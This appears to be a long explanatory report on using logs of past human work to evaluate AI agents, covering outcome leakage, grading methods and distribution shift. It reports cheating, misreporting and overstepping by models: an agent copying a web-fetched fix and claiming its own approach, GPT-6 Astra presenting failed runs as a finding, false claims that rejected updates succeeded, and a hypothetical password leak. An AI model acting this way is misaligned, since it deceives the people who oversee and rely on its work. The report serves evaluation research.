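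For logged decisions, a common version sets a limit, Λ, on how far hidden information could have multiplied or divided the odds of the recorded action. According to the record, a suspicious request has a 10% chance of being refunded, or odds of 1:9. With Λ = 2, the true odds for any one such request could be anywhere from 1:18 to 2:9. The tester then looks for the probabilities within these limits that make the agent look worst, and those that make it look best, while keeping the total number of refunds consistent with the record.

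| Λ | Possible chance that a clerk refunds a given suspicious request | Possible success rate of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing hidden) | 10% | 67.5% |
| 1.5 | 7–14% | 61–77% |
| 2 | 5–18% | 58–81% |
| 3 | 4–25% | 55–86% |
| No limit | 0–100% | 45–95% |

Suppose the firm will deploy the agent only if at least 60% of its refunds go to genuine claims. The estimate of 67.5% meets this requirement, but a hidden factor with Λ of about 1.7 could bring it down to 60%. The manager can ask the clerks whether a hidden factor that strong is plausible. In the earlier example, where clerks went by how honest people sounded on the phone, they refunded 23% of the suspicious claims that were genuine and 7% of those that were false, which gives a Λ of about 2.7. If clerks could plausibly sort claims that well, the log doesn't support deployment.

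The data can't tell us the right value of Λ, but the recorded factors give a sense of scale. For instance, removing the suspicious flag changes the apparent odds of a refund ninefold. A hidden factor far weaker than the flag would be enough to overturn the firm's decision, so I am reluctant to call this estimate robust.

 

### Tasks that drop out before the test

Sensitivity analysis works on cases that are in the log, but many pieces of past work never become test tasks. The best-documented example is *EnterpriseClawBench*, a test built from requests that employees of an AI startup made to the company's own AI agent between March and May 2026. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered 5,291 tasks from the archive and kept 852, or 16%.

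An automated process removed the rest in stages. It rejected messages too short to contain a task, such as a lone question mark. It also rejected tasks that relied on broken web links or on input files it couldn't find, including a request to analyse a recording whose transcript had disappeared. It then dropped requests that made no sense on their own. In one, an employee had told the agent to deliver something automatically, and the agent had asked what the employee wanted. Finally, the process rewrote each remaining conversation as a single complete instruction.

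Each of these steps has a good reason. If a file is missing, for example, we can't learn anything about the agent from a failure. But the filters also remove much of what makes office work difficult: finding the right document, working out what a colleague meant, and coping with a website that has changed. Scores on the remaining tasks therefore probably overstate how useful an agent would be across the whole archive. Some effects lower the scores instead, because a single instruction gives the employee no chance to correct a misunderstanding halfway through, and a few of the rejected tasks may have been easy.

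The bias more clearly favours the agent on safety. An agent given an unclear request to deliver something might send a confidential file to the wrong person instead of asking first. Live web pages can contain hostile instructions, and privacy checks may remove the documents that an agent could leak. A low rate of harm on self-contained tasks in a sealed workspace is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in any of these situations.

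Reweighting can't restore a category that the filters removed entirely. Suppose an agent completes 75% of the 852 tasks. If all 5,291 records count as tasks, its success rate on the whole archive could be anywhere from 12% to 96%. A firm can narrow that range by drawing 100 rejected records at random and having staff sort them into noise, lost files and real work that was hard to reproduce. Records of people's own work would probably lose even more tasks, because the startup's agent at least received its requests and files through one system.

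### Things that people didn't do

Logs leave out the actions employees didn't take, and that restraint is much of what makes an employee safe. A database administrator may go ten years without deleting any customer records, despite having permission to. The administrator may have feared dismissal or seen no reason to delete anything, so the lack of deletions can't be used to estimate what an agent with the same password would do. Similarly, if an engineer had noticed the secret token that GPT-6 Astra used to read Slack messages and left it alone, there would be no log entry.

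The absence of an entry is also ambiguous. The engineer may have decided against using the token, never seen it, or lacked the access to use it. The reason matters for predicting what an agent will do, because an agent might search more thoroughly than any engineer and find opportunities that people missed.

Records of human work can also leave out the mistakes that colleagues caught. Suppose that clerks make a serious mistake in 5% of cases and a colleague catches four out of five of these before the work goes out. The log then shows an error rate of 1%. An agent that makes serious mistakes in 3% of cases looks three times as bad as the clerks, although it makes fewer mistakes than they do. If no one reviews the agent's work, all of its mistakes reach customers and the firm is worse off. If the same colleague reviews it and catches the same share, the final rate is 0.6% and the firm is better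 off. The firm can't distinguish these cases using the log, because the log doesn't include the colleague's corrections.

Firms can recover some of what these records leave out. Comparing staff access rights with records of their use shows which powers staff had but didn't use. Draft histories show some of the corrections, and firms can ask reviewers to note what they changed. Testers can then build tasks around the unused powers to see whether the agent leaves them alone, even if no log of human work contains an example.

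## How can a known outcome leak into a replayed task?

By the time a firm replays an incident, someone has solved it, and traces of the solution may remain in the files, the search index, the wording of the ticket or the model itself. Outcome leakage occurs when information from after the moment of decision reaches the agent or the grader during a replay. If it reaches the agent, the replay measures how the agent acts with information that the engineer didn't have at the time and that the agent won't have on the job.

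### Outcomes the model learned in training

A language model's training data may describe an event that a tester later asks the model to handle. Share prices are a clear example because the outcomes are public and exact. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, and it got the direction right 75% of the time. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is compatible with the model having no knowledge of the outcomes.

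Memory of this kind can make a trading agent look skilled in a backtest, a replay of past markets. *Profit Mirage* (2025) ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. All five did much worse in late 2024 than in a 2021 period with similar market conditions. Reading the test's code would not reveal the problem because, as *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) points out, an agent can bring in future information from its training even if the code gives it only documents from the right date.

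Outcomes in a firm's private records are probably less likely to leak through training data, because most office tickets never appear in public text. Outcomes can easily leak this way for open-source software, for large outages with a published post-mortem, and for an AI company that trains models on its own staff's work.

### Files from after the fix

Software tasks provide the best measurements of leakage, because a tester can remove the leaked material and run the same tasks again. Programmers keep their code in Git, which stores each version as a "commit". To rebuild an old bug, a tester resets the project to the last commit before the fix. This restores the old files, but later commits, including the fix, can remain in the project's hidden history, and a single command will print them.

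Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found such commits in the test environments of a widely used set of 300 tasks. The code that built the environments had removed them only from Python projects. In the other projects, an agent could find a code change's number in the task description, look it up in the commit history and read the reference fix. Zheng and colleagues ran eight models before and after removing the later commits, and none scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. They ran each model only once per condition, so a fall of two points, or six tasks, could be chance, but chance alone is unlikely to have kept all eight from improving.

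In a larger matched test, *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) compared the public environments for 731 SWE-Bench-Pro tasks with copies that had the same working files but no later commits. The test used five runs per model.

| Model | Solved with later commits readable | Solved with later commits removed | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
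| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 |
| Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.57% | 57.45% | 1.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 |

Most of the other models' scores changed by less than a point. The paper's summary reports inflation of up to 6.9%, but its results for Qwen3-Coder Next show twice that much. The leak also affects the ranking, since Qwen3-Coder Next was level with Opus 4.6 in the leaky environments but seven points behind it in the clean ones. The earlier hope that a shared bias would cancel out when a tester compares two policies fails here, because the leak inflates some models' scores more than others.

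The size of the leak depends on the agent's habits. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to read the project's history before editing, its score rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Its score in the clean environment was 49.7%. Reading the history is good practice among programmers, so a leaky test can raise an agent's score because the agent is thorough, and readers may mistake the gain for skill at fixing bugs.

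The tester's own files can also contain the answer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes an early version of its test that pointed the agent to a folder of build instructions that also held the developers' patch. On one bug in the PHP language, the agent's first six tool calls all went to that folder, and its edits were identical to the patch.

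### Search results and documents with the wrong date

Agents with web access can fetch the answer directly. In another case from Le and colleagues, an agent working on a bug in a Go package began with four web requests, and the last one retrieved the developers' fix. The agent then reported that it had followed the same approach.

A search restricted to old pages can still reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, with results limited to January–September 2024. One page was dated January but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, announced that October. Websites often update a page without changing its date. The ranking of results can also reveal later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned mostly US politics, an association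 that formed only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

A firm's internal search has the same weakness. After the payments database failed, someone may have added a line about memory on node 3 to the troubleshooting guide, and the guide may still show the date of its first version.

Even an error of a few minutes can matter. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.07% when Wang matched them by minute of publication and traded at the next opening price. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, which the first version used to trade at that day's closing price. Many ticket systems would allow the same mistake because they store a date without a time or keep only the latest value of a field.

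### Descriptions written with hindsight

The person or model that turns an old record into a task has usually seen how the work ended. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents*, asked models which files a programmer would need to change, using 100 completed changes to two software projects. They produced four descriptions of each change, from minimal to detailed, and removed file names, folder names and newly invented terms from all of them. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if the model names exactly the right files and 0 if it names none of them. With no extra tools, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.34 with the minimal descriptions to 0.54 with the most detailed in the first project, and from 0.21 to 0.34 in the second.

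Part of this gain is fair, since a fuller request helps anyone. But whoever received the original request did not have the detail drawn from the finished change, and deleting the obvious giveaways did not remove the effect of that detail. Zhong and colleagues converted whole office conversations into single instructions, which carries a similar risk because an employee's later corrections may end up in the opening request.

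The choice of tasks can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the question is being scored in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been settled before 2026. In one published set of forecasting questions, at least 3.8% had settled early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for similar reasons. An archive of solved incidents gives a milder hint, because every ticket in it has a cause that somebody found.

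### Traces of the person's own response

In hospital records, an outcome can leak through the actions of staff who already suspect it. Some hospitals use prediction models to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and starts antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal definition. Those orders enter the record, so a model that uses the record can base its prediction on the doctor's suspicion.

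Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that sepsis models scored worse when the test used only data from before clinicians had recognised the illness. A score that depends on the clinicians' own orders overstates how much warning the model would give them.

The database ticket can contain clues similar to the blood culture. If the prefix ends after the engineer has opened node 3's system log, the agent knows where to look. A ticket's category, priority and assigned team may reflect the final diagnosis, even though they appear at the top of the form. Recorded-response replay has a subtler leak, because an agent can work out the engineer's steps by noticing which commands return something.

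Whether such traces count as leakage depends on the job the agent will do. If it will take over from an engineer halfway through a task, the replay can include her earlier steps. If it will receive tickets as they open, the replay should start when the ticket opens.

### Does it work to tell the model to ignore what it knows?

The simplest remedy is an instruction such as "use only what was known before January 2023". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested it on nine models and more than 470 forecasting questions. Some questions had been settled before every model's training cutoff, and the rest after every cutoff. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the performance gap between them. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training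 data contains much more about elections than about company figures.

To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, when one model's training data had already ended and the other's had not. They used the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast (lower is better). The model with the later cutoff scored 0.136 and the other scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, the model with the later cutoff did slightly worse, a reversal that question difficulty can't explain.

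Reading the model's reasoning does not solve the problem either. Under the instruction, almost 99% of the reasoning from models trained to reason at length did not refer to later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others.

Hiding names and dates reduces the bias somewhat, but *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system that uses this method, does not claim that it eliminates the bias. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) instead run the model twice for each word, once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to draw out its memories, then subtract part of the second result from the first. Across eleven models, this modestly raised the correlation between rankings on 2010–2020 data and rankings on 2025 data, from 0.78 to 0.85. The method requires access to the model's raw word scores, which a firm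 renting a commercial model often lacks.

### Leakage and safety results

Leakage probably makes an agent look safer as well as more capable. An agent that already knows the cause has less reason to open unfamiliar files, try commands or look for credentials, which are the steps where it could do damage. This is an inference, since none of the comparisons above counted harmful actions.

Suppose an agent normally issues 40 commands per ticket but only 10 when the ticket leaks the answer, and one command in 10,000 is harmful. The agent would then do harm in about 0.4% of ordinary tickets and 0.1% of those that leak. If a quarter of the replayed tickets leak, the measured rate would be about 0.33%, roughly a fifth too low. The error would be larger if harmful commands were concentrated in the exploration that the agent skips. Leaked files can also reveal to the agent that it is being tested,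 which may separately change its behavior.

A leak can also make an agent look worse than it is, because a tester might count its use of a leaked patch as cheating. Sometimes that would be right. But the agent in the PHP case had instructions to consult the folder that held the answer, so its behavior is weak evidence of whether it would break into files it had no permission to read.

### Cleaning the environment and closing the network

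Each of the usual remedies blocks only some leaks. Blocking the internet stops an agent from fetching the fix, provided that the block covers the whole machine. Le and colleagues warn that an agent without a search tool can still download pages from the command line. Gupta and colleagues measured the falls in the table with internet access already off, so blocking the internet does not stop leaks from later files on the machine itself. It also removes web pages that the original programmer could read.

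Removing later commits deals with those files, but testers disagree about how much to remove. Gupta and colleagues kept the history up to the date of the task. Le and colleagues delete all of it, partly because an agent found an older fix for a related bug and copied its pattern. The programmer could have read that older fix at the time, so deleting it handicaps the agent instead of preventing a leak. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) counts an otherwise successful run as a failure if the agent used either of the two main commands for reading history. This rule is easy to enforce, but it penalizes agents for reading the history, which is ordinary good practice. Keeping the history up to the task's date is better for estimating how an agent would perform at work.

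The cleaning itself also needs to be checked. *SWE-Time* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines automated checks for later evidence with a human review of every task for indirect hints. Wang's check replaces every price and headline after a chosen date with random ones and feeds the model's recorded replies back in. It passes only if everything the agent saw up to that date stays identical. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but only when the chosen dates fell on days when the agent made a decision. A firm could run the same check by scrambling everything in its archive dated after the ticket opened. The check can't detect what the model remembers from training.

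### Tasks newer than the model

The most reliable protection against leaks from a model's memory is to use events from after its training. A developer's published cutoff date is only a rough guide to when that training ended. Paleka and colleagues got a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 to give the date of a meeting in mid-November, though they concede that it may have guessed. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence of the opposite error, in which a model's knowledge ended months before the stated date. The release date is a safer cutoff because a fixed model can't learn anything after it, unless the developer adds newer facts to the model's standing instructions.

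Testing a model only on tickets from after its release leaves a small sample. A firm with 100 suitable tickets a month would have 200 after two months, and a success rate of 75% would then have a standard error of about three percentage points. That sample would be far too small to measure rare harms. The newest models, which firms most want to test, have the fewest post-release tickets. Even when a ticket is only a week old, its outcome can still leak through its files, its description or the engineer's notes.

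### Silent prospective running

The strongest remedy is to record the agent's choices before the outcome exists, so that the model can't remember it and no file can contain it. In silent prospective running, the agent receives each new ticket as it arrives and records what it would do, while staff do the work without seeing its answer. The firm later compares the agent's choice with what happened. In forecasting, the equivalent is predicting events that haven't happened yet, which Paleka and colleagues call the gold standard.

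But it is slow. At 100 tickets a month, a test on 1,000 tickets takes ten months, by which time the firm may want a newer model. Wang raises the same objection to live trading contests, because each day happens only once and next year's model can never compete on it. A firm can recover part of the benefit by saving a complete copy of each ticket and its surroundings when the ticket opens. Later models can then replay these copies without seeing files created afterward, though the models may still have learned the outcomes in training.

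Silent running also leaves the same gap as the refused refunds did. If the agent would have restarted the cluster and the engineer didn't, nobody learns what the restart would have done. The agent can at most read live systems and commit to a diagnosis and a first step.

Running the agent in real time also doesn't stop it from seeing traces of the staff's work. A sepsis model that runs silently on a ward still reads the doctors' orders as they come in. To avoid this, the firm has to record the agent's final answer before anyone starts work on the ticket.

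## How can work be graded when the agent does it differently?

An agent that gets no hints from the record will often do something the engineer didn't do. Counting how often the two agree is a poor measure of quality, though it is the easiest way to score the agent. If an engineer restarted a crashing service every Monday and the agent found and repaired the fault that made it crash, the agent would score zero for a better solution. If a clerk misread a date and refused a genuine claim, an agent that misread the same date would score a match. If an engineer freed disk space by moving old log files, an agent that compressed the files and an agent that deleted the customer database would both score zero.

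Agreement with staff can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose each case has two possible answers and the staff are right 85% of the time. An agent that is always right agrees with them in 85% of cases, while an agent that copies all their errors agrees in 100%. Agreement shows how much would change if the agent took over, but not whether the change would be an improvement.

### Tests taken from the original work

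A programmer who fixes a bug usually also writes tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. SWE-bench runs such tests on the agent's code, so an agent can solve the problem in its own way and still pass. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to check.

The clearest measurement of what they miss is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks from three open-source projects, along with 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each change.

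The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR treats the other 32% as noise in the reviews and divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

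Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported bug, which matters much more to a firm planning to let an agent work unattended. The gap also affects estimates of how long a task an agent can handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers.

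The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt, whereas a programmer would normally revise a change after a review. But it also favored them, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so the gap may be quite different for the models of late 2026. The gap also varied from 18 points in one project to 43 in another. A firm therefore can't reliably correct its own test scores by subtracting 24 points.

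### Written criteria

A second method is to list what a good result must contain and grade each item separately. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that the company Cognition published in June 2026, adds this kind of grading to testing. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each writing its tasks and criteria, which include whether a change would bring back old faults. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scores 49.1% on FrontierCode's second version.

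Grading by adding up points for separate criteria can miss a fatal flaw. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the regular work of their own research organisation, Epoch AI. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under study. An experiment with that flaw could still earn points for its code, charts and write-up.

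The 65% also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on the tasks in the test.

If a tester bases the criteria on what the engineer did, the criteria still measure agreement with the engineer. For example, "checks the listeners on each node" penalises an agent that found the cause by a shorter route, while "identifies why node 3 stopped accepting connections" does not. The tester can also forbid specific harms, such as deleting data, but only those the tester foresees.

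### Comparing the agent's product with the professional's

Experts can judge qualities that are hard to put in a list. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, began with detailed criteria for each project but switched to a direct comparison after finding that a design could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. The index has 240 projects, most of them past jobs from freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

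For each project, evaluators see the client's brief, the input files, the professional's product and the agent's. The agent succeeds if its product satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and if a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Three evaluators judge independently, and the majority decides.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. Part of the rise to 15.8% came from the extra support the Center gave the newer agents, which included up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. A firm that runs Fable 5 with less support should expect a lower success rate.

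A second freelancer would probably also fall short of the first on some projects, so a score of 100% on this index is above the human level. The evaluators know which product is the reference, so the comparison is not blind. METR hid who wrote each code change, but a maintainer might have recognised a human change that was already in the project.

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent had succeeded, but two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. When nearly every project fails, high agreement is weak evidence that evaluators can recognise acceptable work. Agreement is much more informative at a success rate of 41%, where random judgements would agree only about half the time.

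Even careful evaluators can miss a defect when the work looks good. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. Someone who looked only at the picture would have approved the work.

### Acceptance by the people who would use the result

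METR's maintainers would have to maintain any code they accepted, so they have reasons to object that no test covers. For the same reason, a firm could ask its on-call team whether it would keep an agent's repair, or its claims department whether it would send an agent's letter. Of the four methods, asking these teams is the closest to the decision the firm faces.

But the answer depends on who is asked and when. The maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for human changes reflects both personal taste and standards that may have shifted since the original work. On average, they rated those changes about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many rejections were probably over details. Users can also mistakenly accept a repair that fails a month later.

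Users mostly judge what they receive. Suppose an agent repairs the payments database but, while doing so, copies an administrator's password into a chat channel and switches off a memory alert. The test passes because clients can connect, and the agent's report meets the criteria because it names the right cause. An expert prefers the report to the engineer's two-line note, and the on-call team gladly accepts the repair. The run gets full marks under all four methods unless somebody looks at the steps the agent took.

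### Grading conduct separately

Bad conduct can even produce good results, because cheating raises an agent's score if the grader doesn't notice it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other publicly available model it had tested in the same setup.

Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, graded the two things separately. They gave 19 models 41 office tasks, three times each, in simulated copies of ten business products such as Salesforce and Slack. In one task, the agent has to write a note on a patient's support ticket and then tell the clinic that the record is up to date. The system rejects the note. If the agent still tells the clinic that the update went through, its message looks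 good to anyone who can't see the rejection.

Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation, and 290 contained a false claim about an action or a record. These rates don't apply to ordinary office work, because every task contained something that could lead the agent astray. More generally, an agent can behave well without doing the task well. Nova Pro and GPT-6 Astra both committed violations in 22–24% of their answered runs, among the lowest rates of any model, but Astra did the task correctly in 88 of its 123 runs and Nova Pro in only 30. If a firm combined conduct and results in one score, it could not tell whether an agent was cautious but ineffective or capable but reckless.

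Grading conduct requires a fuller record than grading results does. Sadon and colleagues passed every call through software that stored its full content, blocked any change and kept the blocked attempts as evidence. In practice, a firm needs to keep:

- every command and message in full, including those that failed or that the system refused;
- everything the agent read, which shows whether it opened a secret or saw a warning before it acted;
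- the instructions and permissions in force at the time, which separate a forbidden step from an authorised one;
- the state of the systems before and after, including parts that the task did not concern;
- the agent's final report, so that a grader can compare its claims with events.

Few firms have records like these of their employees' work. A firm can still grade an agent's conduct against its rules, but it usually can't tell whether the agent breaks them more often than employees did.

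### Correcting a cheap grader with a few expert labels

Expert grading is slow. Evaluations for the Remote Labor Index took 11 minutes on average, and each project needed three. Many testers therefore use a language model to grade the work, which is only useful if its scores track human scores.

Zhong and colleagues checked this for EnterpriseClawBench, the test built from an AI startup's office requests. Its grader first runs fixed checks, such as whether the file opens, and then a language model scores accuracy, relevance, depth, usefulness and communication. People also scored 48 of these outputs, half text and half visual, such as slides and web pages.

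| | Text (24 outputs) | Visual (24 outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the AI grader and people | 0.79 | −0.26 |
| Average error of the AI grader, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Rank correlation between two AI graders, on a larger set | 0.92 | 0.87 |

With 24 outputs, the true correlation for visual work could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.2. The grader is very unlikely to be ranking visual work well, though it may not be ranking it backwards. A second AI grader largely agreed with the first on visual work, so agreement between AI graders can't replace checking their grades against people's.

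If a grader is imperfect but informative, a firm can correct its average. The cheap grader scores all N runs, and experts also score a random sample of n. Write g for the cheap score and h for the expert's score. The corrected estimate is

V̂ = (1/N) · Σ gᵢ + (1/n) · Σ (hⱼ − gⱼ),

where the first sum covers all runs and the second covers the sample. Suppose the cheap grader passes 80% of 1,000 runs. In a random sample of 100, it also passes 80, but the experts reject 22 of those and accept two that it failed. The experts therefore pass 60, the correction is −20 points, and the estimate is 60%.

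The correction removes the bias but may add little precision. In this example, it lowers the standard error only from 4.9 points, using the 100 expert labels alone, to about 4.6, because the grader and the experts disagree on nearly a quarter of the runs. If they disagreed on only 6%, the standard error would fall to just under three points, and the 100 labels with the correction would give as much precision as about 300 labels alone. The expert-labeled sample has to be random, and a firm should correct text and visual work separately if the grader handles them as differently as Zhong and colleagues found.

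A correction to an AI judge that works for some agents can fail for newer ones. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human graders' rate of 3.3%. It then used the judge on two newer models. Human graders passed 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, while the judge passed 43. For Claude Opus 4.8, human graders passed 20 and the judge passed 45. The judge therefore overstated the two models' success rates by factors of 2.9 and 2.3, though it still ranked the agents in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90.

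The Center's explanation is that the judge can't operate professional software well enough to find hidden faults, such as the malformed model behind GPT-5.5's bathroom picture. Older agents often delivered visibly broken work, so this weakness hardly mattered when the Center adjusted the judge. A firm that adjusts a grader on its own staff's past work runs a similar risk, because people seldom attach a polished picture to a model they haven't built. For each new agent, the firm needs experts to label some runs that the grader passed and some that it failed.

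## Do past tasks predict how the agent will behave on future ones?

Even if experts grade every replayed run correctly, the forecast can be wrong, because the replay uses last year's tasks and the agent will work on next year's. A difference between the situations in the log and those the agent will meet is called distribution shift. It can happen because the mix of familiar tasks changes, new kinds of task arrive, or people change what they ask for and how closely they check the work once an agent is doing it.

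### A different mix of the same tasks

Suppose a firm has simple tasks, such as resetting a password, and complex ones, such as moving a customer's data to another system. In replay, the agent makes a harmful error on 0.1% of the simple tasks and 2% of the complex ones. Simple tasks make up 90% of the log, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. The firm expects only 60% of next year's tasks to be simple, which would raise the rate to 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%, about three times as high, even though the agent hasn't changed.

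A tester who expects the change can correct for it by reweighting, as with the changed mix of refund requests. Write pₖ for the share of task type k in the log, qₖ for its share next year, and hₖ for the agent's rate of harmful errors on it. The future rate is

H = Σₖ qₖ · hₖ = Σₖ pₖ · (qₖ / pₖ) · hₖ.

Each simple task in the log gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67, and each complex task gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4. The tester can choose to replay more complex tasks, whereas the number of suspicious refunds that last year's clerks granted is fixed. With 10,000 replays in the log's proportions, the standard error of the 0.86% estimate is about 0.18 percentage points, because only 1,000 of the tasks are complex and they account for most of the harm. Replaying 5,000 tasks of each type reduces the standard error to about 0.08 points, if the archive holds that many complex tasks.

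The future mix of tasks is a guess. If simple tasks could make up 50% to 70% of it, the rate could be anywhere from 1.05% down to 0.67%, and a firm should report that range rather than the single figure.

Reweighting also works only if the agent's error rate within each type stays the same. Suppose half of the complex tasks in the log move data within one system, with a 1% rate of harmful errors, and half move it between systems, with a 3% rate. If moves between systems grow to 80% of the complex tasks, the rate for complex tasks rises to 2.6% and the overall rate to 1.10%. Dividing the tasks more finely would fix this if the tickets record which systems were involved. But each group would then contain fewer tasks, and at some point too few to measure a rare error.

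### Tasks of a kind the log doesn't contain

Reweighting can't help with a type of task that never appears in the log. Suppose 10% of next year's tasks will involve a payment system that the firm hasn't bought yet, and the rest will have the mix just described. The familiar tasks contribute 0.9 × 0.86% ≈ 0.77% to the overall rate. The new ones could add between 0 and 10 percentage points, so the overall rate lies between about 0.8% and 10.8%. A manager might accept that much uncertainty about how many tickets an agent resolves, but not about how often it does damage.

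The firm can narrow the range by assuming that payment tasks will resemble its billing tasks, or by writing some payment tasks and testing the agent on them. That assumption is weakest when the agent gains new powers along with the new tasks. An agent that can only read billing records can't send money to the wrong account, however careless it is, so its clean record on billing is little evidence of how it will handle payments.

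Giving the agent new powers can also change a task even when the ticket's wording stays the same. "Customer says she was charged twice" might appear in both years' logs, but next year the agent will be able to issue the refund itself. A tester who sorts tickets by their text would group both under the same type and give the old tickets full weight.

### People who change because the agent is there

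Some changes in the tasks are a response to the agent. Staff who see it handle password resets may start giving it data moves, and a reviewer who has approved 200 correct changes in a row may only skim the next one. Suppose reviewers used to catch four in five harmful errors. On the log's mix of tasks, a tester would expect 0.29% × 0.2 ≈ 0.06% of tasks to end in harm. If the share of simple tasks falls to 75% and reviewers catch only three in five harmful errors, the expected share rises to 0.575% × 0.4 = 0.23%, about four times as high.

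A tester can't weight past tasks in advance to match the future mix, because that mix depends on how people react to an agent they haven't used yet. No choice of weights would capture less careful reviewing, because that isn't a change in the tasks.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued against using the large forecasting models of the time to compare government policies. Many of those models implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation, a trade-off known as the Phillips curve. The relationship did appear in past data, but Lucas showed how it could appear there and still give no guide to policy.

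In his example, sellers see the price of their own goods but not the general level of prices. When prices rise faster than they expected, each seller takes part of the rise as a sign of demand for their own goods and produces more. In simplified form,

output = normal output + b · (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose b is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2%. In a year when inflation reaches 5%, output is 1.5% above normal, and a statistician who studies many such years will find a stable pattern. But the pattern depends on people expecting 2%. If the government holds inflation at 5% for good, people will come to expect 5%, and output will return to normal.

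Lucas argued that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a change in policy. The same applies to replay. A replay that forecasts next month's errors well while staff work as they always have may still fail once the firm tells them to send everything to the agent first.

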